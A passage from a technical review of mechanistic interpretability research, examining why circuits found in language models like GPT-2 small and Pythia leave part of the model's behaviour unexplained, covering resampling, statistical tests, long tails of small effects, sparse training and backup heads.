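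They recommend the ratio of the sums because it gives little weight to prompts where the model hardly has a preference, which makes the figure more stable. But some of those prompts can be informative. Zhang and colleagues found missing heads in the IOI circuit by studying the rare prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The ratio of the sums can also hide errors that cancel. In the example above, the circuit's excess of 0.4 on the last prompt cancels almost half of its total shortfall of 0.9 on the others. The ratio therefore implies a remainder of 5%, but the absolute gaps add up to 1.3 out of 9.1, or 14%.

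### Does a new phrasing need a new circuit?

Méloux and colleagues also ran the search on paraphrased prompts, and the resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for the bootstrap. This suggests that rewording a prompt changes the circuit less than drawing a different sample does. Wu and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that a model uses different circuits for different sentence templates.

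The two averages from Méloux and colleagues do not cover the same cases. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, because these are so simple. On the five combinations of model and task that they tested both ways, the difference is even larger:

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, bootstrap | Error, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
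| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The errors on IOI suggest that something other than the resampling differed between the two tests. In Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 66% with bootstrapped prompts and 65% on the original dataset without resampling, so the bootstrap did not make the circuits worse. On freshly generated, unparaphrased IOI prompts, the error was 15%. Circuits therefore seem harder to find with the original dataset than with the newly generated ones, which may also explain part of the low overlap.

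Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different templates and compared every pair. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Differences between single prompts can't explain this, because they would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

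Both results can be true. Suppose a model uses edges 1–10 for one template and edges 11–20 for another, and every dataset contains the two templates in equal parts. A search that averages over the dataset will find edges 1–20 each time, so its circuits will overlap perfectly even though the circuits for the two templates share no edges. Méloux and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, which could hide such a split. Wu and colleagues report the clearest split in subject-verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Researchers could settle the question by giving each dataset a single template and comparing the averaged circuits.

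A circuit applied to a prompt from a different template can favor the wrong answer, not just leave a large remainder. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and", which has 712 edges, and ran it on a prompt about teachers and parents, whose own circuit has 754. The two circuits share about 164 edges. On the teachers and parents prompt, the full model gave the right verbs 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, and the prompt's own circuit gave them 7 points more. The senators circuit gave the wrong verbs 22 points more than the right ones. Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on another.

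Wu and colleagues think it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. That would follow if every new template needed new edges. But they list 30 subject-verb templates, and the circuits for GPT-2 small formed only two clear groups. On Greater-Than, where the templates differ only in the decade of the start year, the circuits changed gradually from one template to the next. A few circuits might therefore cover most phrasings, although researchers would have to test new phrasings to know.

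Training a model to use fewer weights did not remove the differences between circuits for different prompt templates. Wu and colleagues tested sparse models on two Python tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. As the models got sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from parts that serve many purposes rather than from a single procedure for each task.

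### Testing a circuit that stays fixed

Resampling shows how much a remainder varies but not whether it is small. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, provides five statistical tests for whether it is small. All five take the circuit as given, so they do not account for uncertainty from the search that found it.

The first three are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. The researchers accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
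- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the score of the rest of the model should have no statistical relation to the full model's score. Any relation means that the complement still carries information about the task.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To see how much irrelevant edges matter, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them.

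Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The other four all failed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest to passing, scoring higher than GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, while the others did so on 3–10%. A circuit for induction passed the remaining two tests. The IOI circuit failed both, and the researchers could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness.

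The equivalence test does not account for the size of the gap between circuit and model. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing is also weak evidence when there are few prompts, because the null hypothesis is that circuit and model are equivalent. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

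The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, researchers build 100 random circuits out of paths from the model's input to its output, and the proposed circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of them. The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, because the missing 10% often includes essential ones. So although the IOI circuit leaves a clear remainder, it is far more faithful than a random choice of edges would be.

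The last test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with that from ablating a random circuit. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the complement. But when the replacement activations came from counterfactual prompts, ablating all of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the researchers warn against relying on this test alone.

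Comparisons with random heads can be noisy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares the effect of ablating selected heads with the effect of ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. In OLMo 1B, nine random choices gave results within about one percentage point of each other. In Pythia 1B, the result depended mostly on which heads the random seed picked. The paper recommends using at least five seeds whenever the random heads have a large or unexpected effect.

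### Other training runs and checkpoints

The variation discussed so far is within a single trained model. Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a model with similar performance but different weights. A circuit's remainder could then change because different heads perform the same function, or because the new model performs the task in another way.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers from 50 seeds each and GPT-2 small from five. For every head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other models. In one set of eight-layer models, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell as prompts got longer. Taking the best match somewhat overstates how alike the heads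 are, and heads that attend to the same tokens may still produce different outputs.

An attention head's function seems to carry over better than its position. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Previous-token heads appeared in all sizes after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably between seeds.

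Similar changes happen within one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started to act as a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model did not get worse at IOI, because other heads took over.

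Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the model's IOI performance depends on each step of the algorithm, regardless of which heads carry it out. The final step, in which heads copy the right name and suppress the wrong one, accounted for more than 70% of the effect throughout, and the other steps generally accounted for more than half. A list of heads identified at 20 billion training tokens would have left a much larger remainder at 40 billion, but the description of the algorithm still fitted. They caution that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more than one solution.

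Some seeds lead to a different solution. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), most of the small models trained on nested brackets matched distant brackets with attention heads in the second layer, but one seed reached similar accuracy with heads in the first. Other differences between seeds may only reflect how researchers compare models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two seeds learn the same features in rotated coordinates, so the features match once researchers undo the rotation. Its evidence comes from a toy model and one with 70 million parameters.

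### How to report a remainder

Researchers can report a remainder with two intervals. For the first, they keep the circuit fixed, resample the test prompts 1,000 times, compute the ratio of the sums each time, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. For the second, they also repeat the circuit search on each resampled dataset. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least 100 times, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. In their own bootstrap results, only the single-edge circuit meets this standard, so researchers should report the circuit's size next to the index.

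Prompts generated from the same template are not independent evidence. Wu and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 14 templates, and even 100,000 such prompts would be little evidence about a fifteenth template. It is therefore better to resample whole templates than single prompts, and to keep some templates out of the search and report their remainders separately.

The report also needs a noise floor, the range of results that random choices produce. Researchers can estimate it by scoring random circuits of the same size and by repeating the measurement with new draws of the replacement activations. A refinement that shrinks the remainder by two percentage points means little if new draws alone move it by three. The average absolute gap, in the units of the original score, shows whether errors in opposite directions have cancelled.

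In a made-up example, a circuit has a remainder of 12%, with an interval of 10–14% when the circuit is fixed and 8–21% when the search is repeated. Random circuits of the same size have remainders of 85–100%. On three templates kept out of the search, the circuit's remainder is 13%, 16% and 55%. The circuit is clearly better than chance, and its remainder is about the same on two of the new templates. On the third, the model probably relies on components that the search had no reason to include, so that template is the first place to look for what the hypothesis is missing.

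## Is the remainder made of many small contributions?

Part of a remainder may come from thousands of components that each affect the behaviour a little. Researchers usually build a circuit by ranking a model's edges by the size of their effect and keeping those at the top. A short list explains almost all of the behaviour if the effects shrink quickly down the ranking, but if they shrink slowly, each further percentage point of the behaviour takes more edges to explain than the last. In the second case, a hypothesis can be right about every component it names and still leave a large remainder that no single discovery will explain.

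### A worked illustration

Take a model with 32,000 edges, roughly as many as GPT-2 small has. Suppose the effects simply add up, and the effect of the kth largest edge is proportional to 1/k. The second edge then contributes half as much as the first, and the hundredth contributes a hundredth as much. The top n edges together produce this share of the behaviour:

share(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32,000)

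The denominator is about 10.95. The numerator is close to ln(n) + 0.58, so every doubling of the circuit adds about six percentage points. The first edge contributes 9%, the top 134 contribute half, and the top 1,000 contribute 68%. Reaching 90% takes about 10,700 edges, and reaching 99% takes about 28,700, or nine tenths of the model's edges. The 31,000 edges outside the top 1,000 contribute less than 0.01% each, but together they contribute 32%.

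The result depends heavily on how fast the effects fall. If they fell as 1/k² instead, six edges would give 90% and about 60 would give 99%.

Researchers could check whether a remainder is made of many small contributions by splitting the omitted edges into ten random groups and restoring one group at a time. In the 1/k model with a circuit of 1,000 edges, each group would close about three points of the 32-point gap. If the search had missed one important edge, the group containing it would close most of the gap and the other nine would close little of it. The errors that GPT-2 small makes on IOI do not seem to fit the first pattern, since the heads that Zhang and colleagues selected reproduced far more of them than random additions did.

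In real models, some edges also raise the score while others lower it. Suppose the helpful edges add up to 150% of the model's score and the harmful ones to −50%. A circuit made of the largest helpful edges can then score above 100% while leaving out most of the model, and adding harmful edges brings its score back down. A circuit can also score exactly 100% because the effects of the helpful and harmful edges it leaves out cancel.

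When effects interact, the curve may not reflect the individual effects at all. Suppose the behaviour needs a chain of ten edges and fails if any one is missing. Ablating any one of them removes 100% of the behaviour, so the ten separate effects add up to 1,000%. A circuit with only nine of the ten scores zero. If the search ranks the tenth edge 16,000th, researchers will need to include 16,000 edges to get a working circuit, although the behaviour depends on only ten.

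### Measured curves

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives the fullest curve for IOI. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of web text, ranked its edges with EAP-IG, and kept more and more of them. All other edges carried activations from a prompt with the two names swapped. The table compares the number of edges in the smallest tested circuit that reached each level with the number the 1/k illustration needs.

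| Faithfulness | Edges needed, 1/k illustration | Edges needed, GPT-2 small on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 | 512 |
| 80% | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 6,200 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10,700 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 18,500 | 16,000 |

The real curve starts much more steeply and reaches 85% with a sixth of the edges. It then flattens, and reaching 95% takes about half of the model. The first 512 edges add roughly 0.14 percentage points each, while those between 90% and 95% add roughly 0.0004 points each. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the exact thresholds may be somewhat lower.

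So this model seems to have a compact core for IOI and a very long tail. But the flat stretch could also be there because EAP-IG, which only estimates each edge's effect, ranked a few important edges far too low.

Some evidence suggests that searches miss better circuits. The joint circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition and the box task scored 0.70 on boxes. When they searched on boxes alone, they found a circuit of the same size, 5% of the model's edges, that scored 0.60. Unless the difference is noise, the search on boxes alone missed a better circuit of that size.

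Some behaviours have much steeper curves. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade answers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between the model's judgments on the original and the altered prompt. For one task in Google's Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough. These are medians, so a minority of prompts may need many more. The result may also reveal little about how the model reaches its judgment. If the restored edges carry activations recorded in a normal run, a few late edges can pass on a grade that hundreds of earlier components computed.

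A circuit can seem small when researchers report its share of a model's edges but large when they report the number of edges. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predict gender, looks for circuits with at least 80% faithfulness in steps of 10,000 edges. It calls such circuits quite small because 10,000 edges are under 1% of the total, and even 100,000 are under 7%. But 10,000 edges would be almost a third of the edges in GPT-2 small, and are too many to interpret one by one.

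As the share of a model's edges in a circuit falls, the unexplained remainder can grow. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits contained 29–32% of the edges in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and 2.5–3.2% in the one with 1.4 billion. The divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's rose from 0.23–0.27 to 0.51–0.65, so the larger model's circuits were also less faithful. To find out whether scale makes circuits sparser, researchers would have to compare the models' circuits at the same divergence.

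Many studies report only one point on the curve. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally take the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, usually 80% or more. In the 1/k illustration, a circuit that reaches 80% has only an eighth of the edges needed for 99%, so stopping there would hide most of the tail.

*MIB* avoids choosing a target by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. It then summarises the curve with two areas:

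- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that outperform the full model.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, and scoring too high counts as an error.

For a network with opposing components, only the CMD measures how much of the model's behaviour is missing. But even the CMD can understate the effect of a long tail. The 1/k illustration would have a CMD of about 0.1, even though a circuit with 5% of its edges misses 27% of the behaviour. Half of that 0.1 comes from circuits with more than 20% of the edges, which are too large to interpret. Researchers need the curve itself to see whether a small circuit works.

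A circuit's measured size also depends on the unit of counting. In the benchmark, keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. If a component has 768 neurons, keeping one of them counts as keeping 1/768 of those edges, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. A circuit that uses ten neurons of an MLP looks much larger if the search can only keep or drop the whole MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are sparse when described in terms of single neurons.

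### Checking for large effects that the search missed

Researchers can test whether a long tail hides a few important components without measuring every component separately. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to do this for searches that estimate effects from gradients. Such estimates are necessary in large models because measuring each activation's effect exactly would take a separate run of the model, and DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

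Gradients can badly underestimate a component for two reasons. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query does nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the whole query would move the attention elsewhere. A component can also affect the output both directly and through later layers, in opposite directions. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look far smaller than it is. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems, but they could not guarantee that nothing slipped through. Their diagnostic therefore works as follows:

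1. Set aside the top-ranked components, for example the first 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of the rest, including each component with a probability of, say, 1%. Replace all of their activations at once with those from another prompt and record how much the loss changes.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, compare the average change in runs that replaced it with the average in runs that did not. If effects add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect.
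4. Use a statistical test to find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out for every remaining component.

Suppose the loss rises by 0.52 on average when a subset includes a certain component and by 0.50 when it does not, so the estimated effect is 0.02. If its standard error is 0.01, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the true effect is below about 0.036. The diagnostic reports the highest such limit among all the remaining components.

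Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B. In one case, the ranking had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the limit settled near that effect after relatively few samples. In another, the ranking had missed nothing large, and the limit kept falling as they collected more samples. When researchers study many prompts, the procedure takes much less compute than measuring the top 1,024 components on each prompt.

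The limit applies to each component separately, not to their sum. In the 1/k illustration, the diagnostic would correctly show that no edge outside the top 1,000 contributes more than 0.01%, although together those edges contribute 32%. A large remainder with a low limit therefore points to many small contributions, while a large remainder with a high limit means the search may have missed something important.

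A low limit on a component's effect is weaker evidence when components interact. If either of two components can do the same job alone, replacing only one has no effect. If each has a 1% chance of being in the random subset, both are replaced in only about one run in 10,000, so the test would almost never detect them. The test also limits only a component's average effect, and Kramár and colleagues found that positive and negative effects on different prompts often cancel. A component that raises the loss by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half would look irrelevant.

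### Why small errors matter in a proof

Thousands of small effects may largely cancel on average, but they make guarantees much harder to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to turn explanations of small transformers into proofs that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. The models had one layer and no MLPs, and their only task was to output the largest of several numbers.

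The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows very quickly. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 16.8 million. Someone who understands the model can write a shorter proof. If a head attends more to larger numbers, for example, they can check that pattern in the weights and skip most of the individual inputs. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs. They could also grade an explanation by how close the proven accuracy came to the real accuracy, because a proof based on a poor explanation guarantees less.

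This test is stricter about the remainder than an ablation is. Checking every small deviation from the explanation would make the proof too long, so a short proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once. For example, 10,000 deviations of 0.001 each typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 10 in the worst case. The bound on the error is then a hundred times the typical error, and it gets looser still when one set of deviations feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs.

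Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. That would make the many small terms manageable if they behave like noise, but a few of them could still reinforce each other on some rare input, which a safety guarantee would have to cover. The evidence is also limited to toy models, and even there the team could not much shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the heads write.

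### Is the network messy, or are the methods poor?

In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that interpretability should look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the model. He thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard. Such a result would be useful even before anyone understood the mechanism, because it would rule out every other variable as an important influence.

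Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that circuit research already does this, but that researchers don't reach 99% of the loss even for a single behaviour while keeping the circuit small. Wentworth answered that they were leaving out a central step in science, to keep studying the residue until they do reach 99%.

Shah objected that, with existing methods, a circuit that meets the 99% standard covers a large part of the model. He allowed that the methods might be at fault, but guessed that at that standard the problem reflects "non-sparsity / messiness in the territory", meaning the network itself, in which case better methods would not remove it. Wentworth expected that they would, because he thought current methods were just primitive.

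They agree on more than this suggests. Shah added that he was in favour of studying the residue if that means finding out why the methods fail and then improving them. He was also hopeful about interpretability because he doubted it needs to reach 99% to be useful. Neel Nanda took a similar view in the dialogue, expecting a trade-off between a circuit's size and the loss it recovers.

Elimadi's curve fits Shah's description, since a standard search needed half of GPT-2 small to reach 95% on a very simple task. But concluding that the network is messy assumes that a much smaller circuit wouldn't do as well, and the box task suggests that a search can miss better circuits. *MIB* also found clear differences between methods on the same models and tasks. The best methods estimated effects from gradients or learned directly which components to keep. So at least part of the tail that weaker methods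 find must come from the methods themselves.

Redwood Research's study of induction heads did what Wentworth recommends, and its last refinement was a list of small exceptions. If the remaining 11% consists of hundreds more such exceptions, both men could be right, because patient work would eventually explain the remainder, but the full explanation would no longer be small.

### Changing the network instead of the method

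One way to separate the two possibilities is to apply the same search method to a network trained to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron was therefore connected to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a computation over many parts.

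They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. An edge in this study is a single nonzero weight, a much finer unit than the edges between components in GPT-2 small.

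The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model with similar pretraining loss, at every target loss the researchers tried. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the whole network, so most of their connections play no role in the task.

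The unexplained remainder was larger on harder tasks. The sparse model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. The main parts of this circuit are six channels with 283 connections, but the researchers' description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections. Sparse training reduced the number of connections needed to reach a given accuracy, but the researchers could still make any circuit more accurate by adding more.

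Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models in capability.

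A less drastic change to the training can also shorten the tail. Elimadi trained a second copy of GPT-2 small on the same text, but with small disturbances to its token vectors, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. Both copies got more than 99% of IOI prompts right. The second needed 1,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%, while the first needed 4,000 and 16,000. But the second needed more edges for 70% (1,000 instead of 512), so its circuit had a larger core and a much shorter tail. This training also had a drawback, as the model's score on Greater-Than fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

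Both experiments support Shah's view of ordinary networks, because the same search found much smaller circuits once the network had changed. They also support a weaker version of Wentworth's view. The tasks don't require thousands of contributions, so the tail results from how ordinary training builds the network. However, the searches may work better on sparse or disturbance-resistant models, which would make the dense circuits look larger than they are.

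It is less clear whether an ordinary dense model contains the same compact mechanism beneath its tail of small contributions, though some evidence suggests it does. The bracket circuit takes an average, so the OpenAI researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. The researchers also trained sparse models together with a dense one and learned a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

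If ordinary models do contain such mechanisms, part of the tail may be a side effect of storing many of them in the same space. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes "interference weights", which are useless or harmful to the model and connect unrelated features. If researchers could identify and remove these weights, they might recover a sparse model from a dense one.

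Later work disagrees about how much the sparse circuits explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicates the main OpenAI results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. If the post is right, the 16-fold difference shows that a pruned sparse model can do these tasks with very few edges, but not that the complete model does them the same way.

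## Is the remainder the work of backup pathways?

A backup pathway that is inactive in the intact model can't cause a remainder, because the circuit loses nothing by leaving it out. A remainder arises when two pathways are active at the same time and the hypothesis includes only one of them. An inactive backup can still make important components look unimportant when researchers remove them. Most of the evidence for backups in language models comes from such removals, so it explains less of the remainder than it might seem to.

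### Dormant backups and parallel pathways

Suppose pathway A adds 3 to a model's score, and pathway B adds 2 but only when A is missing. The intact model scores 3, and so does a circuit that contains only A, which leaves no remainder. But if researchers remove A from the model, B adds its 2 and the score falls only to 2. They might conclude that A accounts for a third of the behaviour, although it produces the whole score in the intact model.

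Now suppose A and B each add 1.5 all the time. The model still scores 3, but a circuit with only A scores 1.5, so half of the behaviour is unexplained.

Wang and colleagues describe another possibility, in which two identical circuits run in parallel and the model needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone then gets the full score, and removing either one does not hurt performance.

| Arrangement | Intact model | A alone | Model without A |
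|---|---|---|---|
| B adds 2 only when A is missing | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B each add 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Either A or B is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Running A alone tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and running the model without A tests whether it is necessary. Dormant backups distort the necessity test by taking over when A is removed, while parallel pathways whose effects add to A's create a remainder in the sufficiency test.

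The kind of ablation can determine whether a dormant backup becomes active. In the spare-module example from Redwood Research, a model normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. A circuit made of M1 and M3 would therefore score almost 100% under zero ablation, even though the intact model doesn't use M3. Under resampling it would score much lower, because M2 would still produce a nonzero output and M3 would stay inactive.

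### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads from the IOI circuit at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the right name to the output. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name.

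The 26-head circuit includes these backups. Wang and colleagues compared it with a smaller circuit that left out both the backups and the heads that push against the right answer. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The remainder was small without the backups, which is what we would expect if they are dormant. But the comparison doesn't isolate the backups, because leaving out the opposing heads raises the logit difference.

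Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test to detect backups missing from a circuit. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores. In the first row of the table, removing A leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 2, which shows that the hypothesis omits B.

The 26-head circuit did well on this test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group such as the Name Mover Heads, but badly when they searched for the most damaging set, building it one head at a time. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The sets they found mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, a targeted search may find a few bad ones even if the circuit is nearly complete.

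The IOI circuit also contains parallel pathways. In the intact model, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads both pass on the position of the first "John". A hypothesis that included only one of these groups would probably leave a larger remainder than one that included both.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

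They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by resampling its output. They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls after the ablation, once the later layers have responded. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect larger. After ablations of attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

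Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, as a backup would. In other cases, late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues call this normal suppression "erasure". Compensation was most predictable after ablations of layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs, so the clearest case of self-repair in the study involved very little backup.

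Erasure and a dormant backup look alike in a test of necessity, but a test of sufficiency can distinguish them. Suppose a layer adds 3 and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2, leaving a score of 1. Removing the layer lowers the score by only 1, just as removing A did in the first row of the table. But a circuit that contains the layer without the MLP scores 3, a faithfulness of 300%, whereas the circuit with A alone had a faithfulness of exactly 100%.

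Erasure also accounts for part of the backup behaviour in IOI. When researchers remove the Name Mover Heads, the copy-suppression head has a weaker prediction to respond to, so it suppresses the right answer less.

It is unclear why training produces self-repair, since the intact model never has to work without one of its layers. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it.

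### Self-repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after resampling single heads on ordinary training text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

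In Pythia-1B, they found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP could respond. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation. A head that supports the right token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the stream, and normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. If the size falls from S to S′ and the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the change is

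change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit rises by 0.30 from the amplification and falls by 0.51 from the loss of the head, for a net change of −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Resampling made the residual stream smaller on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. Across many layers and models, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because the share varied so much between tokens that they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair,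 which is a different quantity.

Some of the remaining self-repair came from individual neurons that erased less after an ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer had 11,008 neurons. In Pythia-160M, different neurons compensated on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also found that some of the backup heads in IOI copy names on more general text without any ablation. The heads also started to copy names in IOI when the researchers gave them the input that the Name Mover Heads normally receive. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same cue, and the Name Mover Heads remove it once they have copied the name. The backups would then be inactive on IOI prompts but active elsewhere. If so, omitting them from a hypothesis about name copying in general could leave a remainder,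 even though omitting them leaves none on IOI.

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads show little self-repair. They also expect self-repair to do limited damage to circuit searches, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cutoff for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

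### Two circuits with 4.1% overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model contains several complete circuits for the same task, all active at once. They trained an on/off switch for every edge in GPT-2 small. The training rewarded circuits that were small and accurate, and that left the remaining edges unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

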